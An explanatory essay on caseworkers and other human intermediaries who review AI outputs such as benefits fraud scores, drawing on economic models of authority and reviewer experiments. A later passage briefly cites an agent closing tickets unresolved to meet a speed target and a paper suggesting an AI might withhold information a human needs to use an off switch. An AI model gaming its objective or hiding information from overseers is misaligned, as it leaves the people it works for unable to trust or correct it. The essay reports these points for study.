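# Human intermediaries between AI decision systems and the people they affect

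## People who stand between an automated decision and the person it affects

Governments, banks, hospitals and online platforms use AI systems to score, rank and flag people. They often place an employee between the system's output and the person it affects, to approve the result, pass it on, explain it, answer complaints about it or reconsider it. A person in this position is an intermediary. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that more than forty government policies call for human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

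Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office sees a fraud score high enough that the office's rules call for stopping a claimant's payment. The payment stops only if she approves it, and she must then call the claimant to tell him his money will not arrive on Friday. The claimant is the affected person, meaning the person the decision is about. The caseworker is a reviewer because she has the formal power to change or reject the system's output. If the office gives the phone call to a colleague who cannot reopen the case, that colleague is a liaison, an intermediary who relays or explains the output but has no formal power to change it.

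New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can request a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to assess these requests, and the riskiest go to an employee who approves or declines them, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). Over three years, staff declined around 7,000 of these high-risk requests, which saved less than £5 million. The department paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It is now testing another model, which selects existing claims for review, and according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* it again promises that a member of staff will always decide.

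That promise concerns formal authority, which is the right to decide. A person can have formal authority without real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A reviewer is a nominal approver if the rules require their approval but it makes no difference to the decision.

The caseworker can fail in two opposite ways. She can approve whatever appears on the screen, often through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. A long enough queue will probably have the same effect. She can also replace the output with her own guess while everyone else believes it came from the machine. Suppose the claimant asks why he scored so high, and she doesn't know but says it was probably his change of address. He then spends a week collecting proof of address, which may have had nothing to do with his score.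 *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, therefore treats human intervention as both a remedy and a source of risk.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who want a human in the process rarely say what that human should accomplish, which makes it impossible to tell whether adding one has worked. They list nine possible roles, which overlap and several of which have nothing to do with improving decisions. A division between reviewers and liaisons follows fairly directly from what they write about power, though they do not draw it themselves. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, whereas a liaison who is there to give reasons needs insight into the machine's decision but no power over it.

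| Role | Purpose | Example | Who can fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, fit the output to the individual case, counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient refuses them | Reviewer |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive | Reviewer |
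| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | An official explains why a prisoner will not get parole | Liaison, given insight into the system |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than a set of data | A judge, and not a program, passes sentence | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A doctor remains responsible for a treatment that software recommended | Reviewer; a liaison can only take the blame |
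| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | After a scandal, say, an agency adds a signature and gives the signer no particular task | Either |
| Friction | Slow things down | A person must approve each trade that a high-speed trading program proposes | Reviewer |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job | A doctors' association promotes AI that assists physicians over AI that replaces them | Either |
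| Interface | Connect people with the system | A tax adviser types in a client's details and translates the result | Liaison |

People usually expect these intermediaries to correct the system's errors, and there is some evidence that they do. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that, with no employee involved, charged people with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not respond. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. The difference is large, although the two groups of cases may not have been alike to begin with, and review that still leaves 44 per cent of fraud findings wrong is a weak safeguard.

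It is harder to say which role protects dignity. Some people hold that a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane, in which case a kind liaison would be enough. Crootof and colleagues find it easier to accept the weaker claim that the person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering individual circumstances or letting the claimant contest the result. That requires a reviewer, or at least a liaison who can reach one.

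A caseworker with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision can fairly be held accountable for it, but one without them can still take the blame. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for the second caseworker. Blaming her may benefit her employer, because it keeps attention off the people who designed, bought or deployed the system. Crootof and colleagues are also wary of professionals who defend their own jobs by pointing to the errors they would catch. The argument may be sincere, but it obscures the option of demanding a more accurate algorithm.

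### Speaking for the system and for the claimant

An intermediary in the interface role has to pass information in both directions, which the word "review" obscures. The tax adviser in the table translates a program's jargon for the client. Crootof and colleagues pair this example with a physician who turns a patient's vague account of symptoms into medical terms that an algorithm can process.

The caseworker represents both the system and the claimant. She tells the claimant what a score means for his money, and he will take her explanation as the system's reasons, whether or not it matches them. She is also supposed to speak for him by getting facts about his situation to a point where they can change the result. For example, he may have spent six weeks abroad nursing his mother, or the second name on his lease may be his brother's.

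The feedback from a human reviewer to the model can contain very little information. A graphic in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the British process, in which the model scores a claim, payment pauses, a human reviews the case, and the outcome goes back into the algorithm. Whoever retrains the model learns from "claim correct" that the flag was a false alarm, but the explanation, such as a brother's name on the lease, stays in the caseworker's notes, if she made any. A careless rejection does more damage because it would go back as a confirmed case of fraud, and the model's mistake would then count as evidence that it was right.

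Claimants can also write to their case managers directly in an online journal. They send about two million messages a month, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). The Department for Work and Pensions now runs an algorithm that predicts from a message's wording whether it may indicate a risk of harm. The department's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes the algorithm's purpose as helping staff answer urgent messages sooner. This seems sensible given the volume, but it means that a second AI system influences how soon a case manager reads what a claimant says about the first.

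### The information gap and its causes

The information gap is the difference between what the system uses to reach an output and what the intermediary can see, read and understand. The system, in turn, lacks local knowledge, which is the facts about the case that the intermediary or the affected person has. The information gap has separate causes that need different fixes, although people tend to lump them together as "the black box".

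Part of the difficulty for a caseworker is volume. A model can learn from years of past claims, while the caseworker has one file open and more waiting. A good summary would help her.

Neither a summary nor more reading time would help a caseworker understand an opaque model. Crootof and colleagues point out that even the designers of some deep learning models cannot explain how the model reached a particular conclusion. The caseworker could then have every input in front of her and still not know which ones mattered. If she explains the score anyway, she is rationalising after the fact, and the claimant may go back to collecting proof of address that had no bearing on the score.

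Secrecy, by contrast, is a choice. Companies that sell scoring software may treat its workings as a trade secret. The developer of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, declined on that ground to disclose how it weighs its factors, so the judges who received the scores did not know either. Public bodies also withhold details. The DWP blacked out 17 fields in its published official record of the advances model, including those on the quantity of data and how the department collects and shares it. Trendall reports that the department thinks the details could help fraudsters. These redactions keep information from the public, though not necessarily from caseworkers. But a caseworker who knows why the model flagged someone and is not allowed to tell them can do little as a liaison.

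Intermediaries may also have little time to review a decision. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites an estimate from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That estimate covers the whole decision, so the time available to check a computer's warning may be even shorter.

More time, better explanations and full disclosure would not supply facts that never entered the records. The clearest recent case involved data matching, not AI. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began a large-scale search of Home Office travel records for people who had moved abroad and kept claiming Child Benefit. It opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments at the start. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the records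 showed an intention to travel, not whether the person left. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border seemed never to have returned. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* includes the case of a family whose child had a seizure at departure.

Any of the parents who wrongly lost Child Benefit could have cleared the matter up in a sentence or two. HMRC also had a way to catch some of the mistakes without asking them. In a pilot the year before, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs of a continuing UK job and dropped 12 per cent of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the full rollout, HMRC used temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. According to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child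 Benefit fraud*, the check needs "a degree of judgement", and more than 8,000 genuine claimants lost payments without warning. The Detail puts the number at about 13,700.

HMRC later brought back a simpler version of the check and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. The National Audit Office found that 38 per cent of investigated matches in the rollout were ineligible claimants, compared with 54 per cent in the pilot. It warns against reading too much into the comparison because HMRC had changed several things at once. Still, the useful information was already available, some of it in HMRC's own payroll system, and the redesign had removed the step at which someone would have used it.

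### People who only seem to decide

A claimant who hears a human voice on the phone reasonably assumes that a human decided his case. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) separate two questions that usually go together: whether a human has meaningful influence over a case, and whether a human appears to have it.

Apparent and actual human control match in an ordinary courtroom, where a judge visibly decides, and in an openly automated process. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues focus on cases where the two differ. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for arrangements in which a human seems to be in control but is not. (A skeuomorph is a design feature kept as decoration after it has lost its function, like the shutter click on a phone camera.) In "faux automation", people behind the scenes do work that users think a machine is doing.

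For Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, the standard example of a human ornament is a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who turns a driver away because the insurance card is digital and the rules require paper. The clerk has no authority to make an exception, but having a person at the counter makes it seem that a good argument, or an emotional one, might work. The researchers object that human ornaments soothe people without offering them any recourse. They also see a political harm, because the public can hardly debate whether it wants automated benefit decisions if each one appears to come from a caseworker.

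They accept that putting a person in front of an automated system can be worthwhile, since many people would want to hear a grave diagnosis from a doctor even if a machine had made it. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often people are misled. They also concede that their four categories are too neat, because people may notice that a human is involved but misunderstand what the human does. This is probably true of the claimant, who knows there is a caseworker but may be wrong about what she can do for him.

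The guess about the change of address in the benefits office also resembles faux automation, in which people mistake human work for a machine's. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues are concerned with larger operations, such as content moderation that users attribute to an algorithm when many human reviewers do much of it. The harm is much the same, because the affected person directs his complaint at the wrong target.

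Wagner examines rubber-stamping through the question of liability. He uses "quasi-automation" for decision systems that include humans only as a basic rubber stamp and are otherwise completely automated, and he gives three examples. Drivers of partly self-driving cars need around 10 seconds to retake basic control and 30 to 40 to control the car adequately, which is too long in most emergencies. Facebook's moderators get a few seconds per item, and one algorithm chooses what they see while another checks their answers for consistency. Border police receive the names of passengers whom a program has picked out from booking records and social media. Officers can in theory ignore a name, but Wagner argues that they follow up every lead, partly because the searches help calibrate the program, even though each officer is personally liable for mistakes. The border police account is plausible but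 not measured, since it relies partly on conversations with people who know the field.

The legal worry is that rules for fully automated decisions may stop applying once an organisation adds a person, however little that person does. Wagner therefore proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. It is more likely when the person has less time, training or support, has less access to relevant information, has to adapt more to the system, bears more liability when the system fails, or uses her authority to disagree less often.

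### How to tell a nominal approver from a real one

Most of Wagner's signs describe working conditions, which help to establish whether the caseworker could have made a real decision, but not whether she did. The override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change or reject, seems to be more direct evidence and is easy to calculate, but a low rate can have more than one cause. Wagner thinks that a person who very rarely disagrees with the machine most likely has too little agency. A careful caseworker would also approve nearly everything if the fraud model were right 99 times in 100, and her override rate would be almost the same as that of a colleague who approved every case without opening a file.

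A high override rate does not show that human review works well. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point and recommends reading the rate together with the reasons for each rejection, the time reviewers spend, and a close look at individual cases. A caseworker who rejects one in five flags on a hunch has real authority but may be using it harmfully.

The published British figures are too partial to give an override rate. The 7,000 rejected advances are cases in which staff agreed with the model, and Trendall gives no total for the flagged requests that staff let through. Staff do seem to have overruled some flags. The department's own fairness analysis found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, and that these referrals were less likely to prove correct on human review. Staff who simply followed the flags would not have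 produced that pattern. However, it does not show whether they overruled the right ones.

Requiring the caseworker's approval is also not enough. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "gate", who must act before the process can produce a decision, from a human "switch", who can intervene in a system that otherwise runs by itself. The caseworker is a gate because no payment is stopped without her click, but that would still be true if she clicked without looking. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person acting as a switch may protect people better than one who acts as a gate but gives only perfunctory approval.

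A careful caseworker and a colleague who never opens a file differ in what they would do with a wrong score. Nobody can observe that difference when the score is right, which may be true in nearly all cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who lack the practical capacity for independent judgement. It calls for explicit tests of reviewing power, including analysis after the event of whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes. Such a test needs cases in which somebody can establish that the system was wrong. The narrow question is then whether the claimant still lost his money when the score was wrong and the caseworker had the means to find out.

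## Models of authority when the system knows more than its reviewer

Long before companies used AI to detect fraud, economists studied bosses who approve proposals they have not understood. Most later work starts from the model in Aghion and Tirole (1997), *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They had in mind company boards and managers, or thesis advisers and students. In their model, a person with the full right to decide may approve almost everything because checking isn't worth the effort, even if she is neither lazy nor biased.

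### The payoffs and the decision to check

A principal, who has the right to decide, relies on an agent to find a project. In the benefits office, the caseworker would be the principal and the fraud model the agent, and a project would be an action on a claim, such as stopping the payment or asking for a payslip. At least three projects are possible, and they all look alike until somebody investigates.

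The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite gives him a private benefit b, such as perks, better career prospects or an easier job. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and at least one project would be a disaster for each of them.

The congruence parameter α measures how closely the principal's and agent's interests align. If the agent's favourite project goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1. In the simplest version, α is the probability that both prefer the same project, and a project that only the agent prefers is worth nothing to the principal. With α = 0.8, she would have chosen eight in ten of the agent's proposals herself.

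The agent learns what every project is worth with probability e, and otherwise learns nothing. The principal learns it with probability E, which she chooses. A higher E takes more effort, g(E), and each further step takes more than the last.

An informed principal picks her favourite project, whatever the agent proposed. An uninformed principal can pick blindly and risk the disaster, reject the proposal and get zero, or approve it and get αB on average. She approves because αB is positive. The agent then has real authority, although she could have overruled him.

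Her expected payoff is therefore

E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − g(E)

The first term covers the cases where she knows the answer. The second covers those where she doesn't but the agent does. If neither knows, nothing happens and she gets zero.

Becoming informed is worth B to her, minus what she would have got by approving unread, which is αeB. She keeps checking until a little more of it costs as much as it brings in:

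(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Here g′(E) is the cost of the last bit of checking. If the agent is better informed (a higher e) or better aligned (a higher α), approving without reading gives the reviewer better results, so she has less to gain from checking and does less of it.

### A worked example

Let B = 1 and let checking cost cE²/2, so that its marginal cost is cE. The condition becomes E = (1 − αe)/c. Keep α at 0.8 and treat e as fixed, since a trained model doesn't choose its effort.

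| Agent informed (e) | Cost of checking (c) | Principal informed (E) | Proposals overruled, E(1 − α) | Wrong proposals approved, as a share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.24 | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.12 | 2.4% | 17.6% |

In every row, 20 per cent of proposals should be rejected. When the agent becomes better informed, the principal catches 24 per cent of these instead of 60, but her expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.79. Doubling the cost of checking then halves her override rate but lowers her payoff by less than 0.02. An employer who looked only at the payoff would barely notice that half the checking had stopped.

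Overload has the same effect as a higher c. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal whose cost depends on the total attention she gives her several subordinates. With the cost function used here, doubling the number of files halves the attention each one gets. They argue that a firm should always keep its bosses somewhat overloaded, because subordinates work harder on proposals that a busy boss is unlikely to overrule. That argument doesn't apply to a fraud model. A longer queue for the caseworker reduces the office's control but doesn't make the model more accurate.

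The order of events also matters. The formula assumes that the principal decides how much to check before she knows whether a proposal will arrive. This suits decisions about staffing and training, but a caseworker usually sees the flag before deciding how carefully to read the file. Then e drops out and the condition is (1 − α)B = g′(E). With c = 1 and α = 0.8, she would be informed 20 per cent of the time. If a better model raised α to 0.95, she would be informed 5 per cent of the time and would overrule one proposal in 400, although one in 20 deserved it. So better information in the sense of e no longer affects how much she checks, but she still checks less when the model's flags are more often right.

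When a decision is urgent, the reviewer may do best not to check it at all. Suppose a decision loses value as it is delayed, and the reviewer is equally likely to find the answer at any moment she spends looking. Ignoring interest rates, with α = 0.8 she should approve at once if finding the answer takes, on average, at least a quarter of the time before the decision loses all its value. For example, she would approve a decision that loses all its value within an hour without reading it if finding the answer took 15 minutes on average.

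### Refusing to approve without evidence

The uninformed principal approves because a wrong proposal is, on average, no worse for her than doing nothing. This assumption is doubtful for decisions about welfare benefits. Suppose a correct decision to stop a payment is worth B, a wrong one does harm L, and the system is correct with probability α. Approving unread is better than rejecting unread only if αB > (1 − α)L. With α = 0.8, this requires L to be less than four times B. A department that counts its savings and the cost of a few complaints will probably put L well below that, but a claimant who can't pay his rent will not. The caseworker's best policy therefore depends on whose losses she counts.

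Aghion and Tirole deal with a related case in a footnote. They add a project that would leave the principal worse off than doing nothing, and they assume information is "hard", meaning that the other party can verify it without effort. An uninformed principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent discloses information that rules out the harmful project. The agent has a reason to comply, since he gets nothing if no project goes ahead. The principal still can't tell which of the remaining projects is best, so the agent keeps that choice. But she has used her formal authority to avoid the harmful project without investigating the projects herself.

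A caseworker could follow the same rule and refuse to stop a payment until the file contained, say, a payroll record of wages the claimant had not declared. A fraud score alone wouldn't be enough, because she can't verify it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI, similarly counts human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation.

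The rule works only if someone is worse off when the caseworker refuses. That person can be a manager with a savings target, unlike the fraud model, which has no stake in the outcome. The manager could ask the vendor for a tool that attaches the relevant record to each flag. The rule also fails if the caseworker's own target is the number of cases she closes, because refusing would then count against her.

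A result about communication in the same paper suggests that whether the vendor would want to help the reviewer check its system depends on how good the system already is. If the vendor is the agent, it gets a private benefit b whenever its preferred decision goes through. When the reviewer is informed, that happens only if their preferences coincide, so the vendor's average benefit in the example is 0.8b. When she isn't, it happens whenever the system has an answer, so the average is eb. The vendor therefore gains from making its system easier to check at e = 0.5 but loses at e = 0.95.

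### Giving an unpleasant decision to someone in between

Company owners often leave layoffs, restructuring and discipline to managers. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without formalising the idea, that owners may do this to make their promises to workers believable. A manager's interests lie between the owner's and the workers'. Giving the manager the right to decide therefore limits how badly workers can expect to fare, which makes them more willing to join the firm and show initiative. The owner also loses less control than if the workers decided.

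A similar argument could justify using a caseworker. A department that wants claimants to report changes in their circumstances honestly might give the decision to someone known to take hardship seriously. Claimants would then risk less by being open. Appointing her commits the department to taking hardship seriously only if she has the right to decide and her interests differ from the department's. Appointing a liaison who kindly reads out the result, or a reviewer who will be in trouble if she departs from the score, makes no such commitment.

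### Effort and blame

In the authority model, the person who checks a decision also gets the whole benefit of improving it. An employed reviewer does the checking, but most of the benefit goes to other people. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects a reviewer who either accepts an AI system's answer or works the case out independently.

Call the system's chance of being right P_AI and the reviewer's own chance P_H. She gets a reward γ for a correct decision and a penalty β for a wrong one, and independent work costs her λ in time and effort. Accepting the system's answer gives her

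P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

and working the case out gives her

P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

She accepts if the first is at least as large as the second. The terms rearrange to (P_H − P_AI)(γ + β) ≤ λ, which means that the extra accuracy is worth no more to her than the effort. In the form the paper uses, she accepts if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a caseworker who works through a case herself is right 90 per cent of the time, and the system is right 85 per cent of the time. Measured on one scale, her effort counts as 1 and the difference to her between a right and a wrong decision counts as 10. Her extra accuracy is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to her, which is less than the effort, so she accepts the system's less accurate answer. She would accept the answer of any system that was right at least 80 per cent of the time. With the 85 per cent system, she would do the work only if the stakes exceeded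 20. These stakes are her own, such as a mark on her appraisal, and include the claimant's rent only as far as she cares about it.

This reviewer defers too often even though she has no automation bias and knows both probabilities. A bonus of λ/P_H (about 1.11 here) for each correct independent decision would remove the distortion, but it might also lead a reviewer to work out cases that the system handles better. When Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 participants, a bonus offered only when the AI was unsure reduced overreliance, while a flat bonus led people to chase it.

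A supervisor may not know the probabilities that she is assumed to know. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a supervisor who finds out whether the machine was right only if she decides to act. A doctor who decides against a biopsy, for example, may never get a result. The supervisor can therefore regularly overrule the machine without ever learning whether it is better than she is. She can also come to believe wrongly that the machine is better.

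Even a reviewer who reads the file and forms her own view may follow the algorithm against her judgement. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a reviewer for whom a mistake is worse if she made it against the algorithm's recommendation, for example because she may face an audit or a public row. If wrongly stopping a payment and wrongly continuing one are equally bad, a caseworker should keep paying as long as she puts the chance of fraud at 50 per cent or less. Now suppose the system recommends stopping, and paying a fraudster against its advice is three times as bad for her as the same mistake would otherwise be. Her cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent, so she stops paying some claimants who she thinks are probably honest.

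More time or a better summary wouldn't solve that problem. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should recommend the safe option less often, or give no recommendation when it is unsure. Giving no recommendation loses some information, but it lets the reviewer use her own knowledge without fear of contradicting a machine. An employer could presumably address the cause instead, by scrutinizing the mistakes reviewers make when they follow the system as closely as the ones they make when they overrule it.

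Deference can also set in suddenly, after a small increase in the effort a task takes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to do a task herself or give it to an AI system, and how carefully to check the result. In the paper's illustrative numbers, she succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to her. Handing over the task unchecked lowers her expected payoff by 1.4, before counting the effort she saves. If she is poor at checking, she should do every such task herself when it takes effort worth 1.3 and hand over every one unchecked when it takes 1.5, with no intermediate choice being optimal.

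Unchecked delegation can benefit the reviewer but harm her employer. If the effort of doing the task counts as a loss of 2.5 for her, unchecked delegation leaves her better off by 1.1. With the paper's values for the employer, which has more at stake and bears only part of that loss, it leaves the employer worse off by 1.85.

### What happens as the AI improves

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the authority model to AI. The AI investigates in the principal's place. It needs no effort to do so and has a fixed chance E of finding the answer, while a human agent decides how hard to work. The principal can give the final decision to either the AI or the agent.

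The human works less as the AI gets better, whichever of them makes the final decision. If the AI decides, her effort matters only when it has no answer, and even if she decides, she can fall back on the AI's suggestion when she finds nothing herself. Athey and colleagues describe this as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel", and it is stronger when the AI makes the final decision.

In one of their special cases, α = 0.8, B = 1, b = 1 and the human's effort costs e²/2. Without AI, she works as hard as possible and the principal gets 0.8. If an AI with the final decision finds the answer 37.5 per cent of the time, the principal's payoff falls to about 0.69, because the human cuts her effort by the same proportion. The principal does better with this AI than without it only if it finds the answer more than 75 per cent of the time. If the human keeps the final decision, the AI has to find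 the answer at least 80 per cent of the time to be worth having.

In the model, a principal may therefore prefer an "unreliable AI", less capable than the technology allows, so that people stay alert. She may even choose an "antagonistic AI", whose suggestions are so unattractive that the human works harder to avoid them. Either might make sense for a firm choosing projects. In a benefits office, however, claimants would bear any extra errors that reviewers missed, and it would be hard to defend making a fraud model flag more innocent people to keep reviewers alert.

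In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that confident AI predictions reduced people's effort in a fact-checking experiment, but too little to outweigh the value of the information. This is a reason not to degrade the AI on purpose, at least for similar tasks.

The obvious alternative is to pay reviewers for accuracy, but this becomes more expensive as the AI makes fewer errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) assumes that a reviewer's effort matters only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p. Suppose effort e catches a share e of the errors and costs the reviewer e²/2, and she is paid R for each correct result. She then chooses e = pR. For her to catch half the errors, the employer must pay 5 per correct result if the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and 50 if it is wrong 1 per cent of the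 time. More elaborate payment rules slow the rise in pay, but Yin and colleagues prove that no rule based on accuracy alone can stop it.

Their solution is to plant cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and to pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. If 5 per cent of cases are planted and each catch earns 10, the reviewer again chooses to catch half of the errors, however rare unplanted errors have become. The method fits a benefits office quite well, since a planted flag can concern an invented claimant and nobody's payment has to stop. It works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted cases, because otherwise they will read those and accept the AI's answer on the rest without checking.

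Another option is to use an AI system whose weaknesses people can predict. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an account of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends systems that are reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others. Reviewers could then focus on the cases where the system is likely to fail. The article also acknowledges that an organisation may rationally decide to rely on the AI and accept occasional failures.

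An employer may also stop wanting careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a job in which careful work always produces a good result and minimal work does so with probability q. To get careful work, the employer must pay at least the difference in effort between the two, divided by (1 − q), for a good result. If q is 0.9 and the difference is 1, the minimum payment is 10. The paper assumes that AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only a little easier, so the difference grows. If it grows to 1.5, the minimum payment rises to 15. Some employers will then redesign the job around low effort and low pay, even where careful work would create more value overall. A department that did this to its reviewers would be choosing, or at least accepting, nominal approvers.

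### Where the analogy with an employee fails

Unlike an employee, who may gain from a project they propose, a fraud model gains nothing from stopping a payment. Several recent models assume that the AI has no such stake. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) places a wealth manager between a client and an AI system, as the client's agent and the AI's principal. It assumes that the AI carries out a specification and has no interests of its own. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the AI preferences about its conversation with the user but no stake in what the user does, so the AI has no incentive to persuade the user.

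α can be below 1 even without self-interest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody can fully specify an objective, and gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. The agent may also act on information that its principal never sees and would have rejected. Whether a bad proposal comes from greed or a badly written target does not affect the arithmetic of checking, but it does affect the remedy. A bonus or the threat of dismissal might improve a greedy employee's proposals but will do nothing for a fixed scoring model.

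The case for taking the analogy literally is stronger for AI systems that plan and act over many steps. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the economist's assumption that agents maximise utility is more natural for agents built on language models than for people, because developers train these systems to optimise objectives. It adds that a principal who could see an agent's internal states still might not be able to infer its intentions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) infers from the authority model that if an AI system's behaviour depends on how likely a human is to intervene, its beliefs about what the human knows also matter, and it might have a reason to withhold the information she needs to use an off switch. None of this applies to the caseworker's fraud score, because a tool that turns a claim into a number has no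 such beliefs.

The people around the system do have private interests. A vendor wants to renew its contract, and an employer may have promised savings to a minister. Either can influence what the model flags, how easily a reviewer can check its output and what happens to her if she disagrees. The analogy with a self-interested agent therefore fits the vendor or the employer better than it fits the software.

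The authority model leaves out the claimant. B is the value to the principal, so a decision to approve without reading is optimal only for her. Judging whether that decision is acceptable also requires counting the claimant's losses.

### Powerless and powerful rubber stamps

A minister who signs every draft her officials send may have no influence, because she doesn't read the drafts and the officials know it. Or she may be powerful, because the officials have already thrown away every draft she would have refused. Her record of signatures is the same in both cases.

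Suppose, using the numbers from the worked example, that two offices each overrule 4.8 per cent of proposals. In one, 20 per cent of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 24 per cent of those, so 15.2 per cent of all proposals are wrong and go through. In the other, 5 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch 96 per cent of those, so 0.2 per cent of all proposals are wrong and go through.

The prospect of refusal can deter bad proposals. Suppose an official gains 1 if a bad proposal goes through and loses 3 if the minister refuses it. Sending one is worth it only if she catches fewer than a quarter of such proposals. If she would catch more, he doesn't send any, and her override rate for them is zero, just as it would be if she never read anything. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures real authority by counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates has to correct for proposals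 they held back because they expected a refusal.

It is hard to keep a reviewer checking when the prospect of her checks makes officials submit only proposals she would approve. Once every proposal is good, α is 1 and the gain from checking, (1 − α)B, is zero, so a reviewer who weighs only the case in front of her stops reading. The officials will eventually find out. Reputation can help, because a boss who deals with many subordinates over the years may benefit from being known for stepping in when it matters. Otherwise the employer has to pay for checking that seems to produce nothing.

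The caseworker's refusals can discipline only people who hear about them and can respond. A fixed fraud model will keep making the same mistake, but a manager might raise the score at which the office stops payments, or the vendor might fix a faulty feature to avoid losing the contract. If neither hears about her refusals, she can still protect the claimant in front of her, but she won't improve later flags.

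Planted cases would reveal the difference between the two offices that share an override rate of 4.8 per cent. If each office received 100 false flags that nobody had screened out beforehand, reviewers in one would reject about 24 and reviewers in the other about 96.

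## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Researchers can deliberately show reviewers wrong outputs and count how many the reviewers reject, which a benefits office rarely does. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports one of the largest such experiments, which tested whether professionals would correct a biased system that advised them on hiring or lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

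The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of the models. The researchers warned those who got the generic model's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

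Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the professionals who used it chose against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, these reviewers picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A reviewer can apparently go against a system's advice in nearly half of cases and still pass on its bias.

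It is less clear whether they would have corrected the bias if doing so had not reduced their pay. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned more by always following the model, whichever one they had, so correcting the generic model meant giving up money. Many real employers unintentionally create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common that attitude is, but an office that expects its reviewers to resist a biased model probably shouldn't assume that they will apply their own norms at work.

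### How good a reviewer has to be

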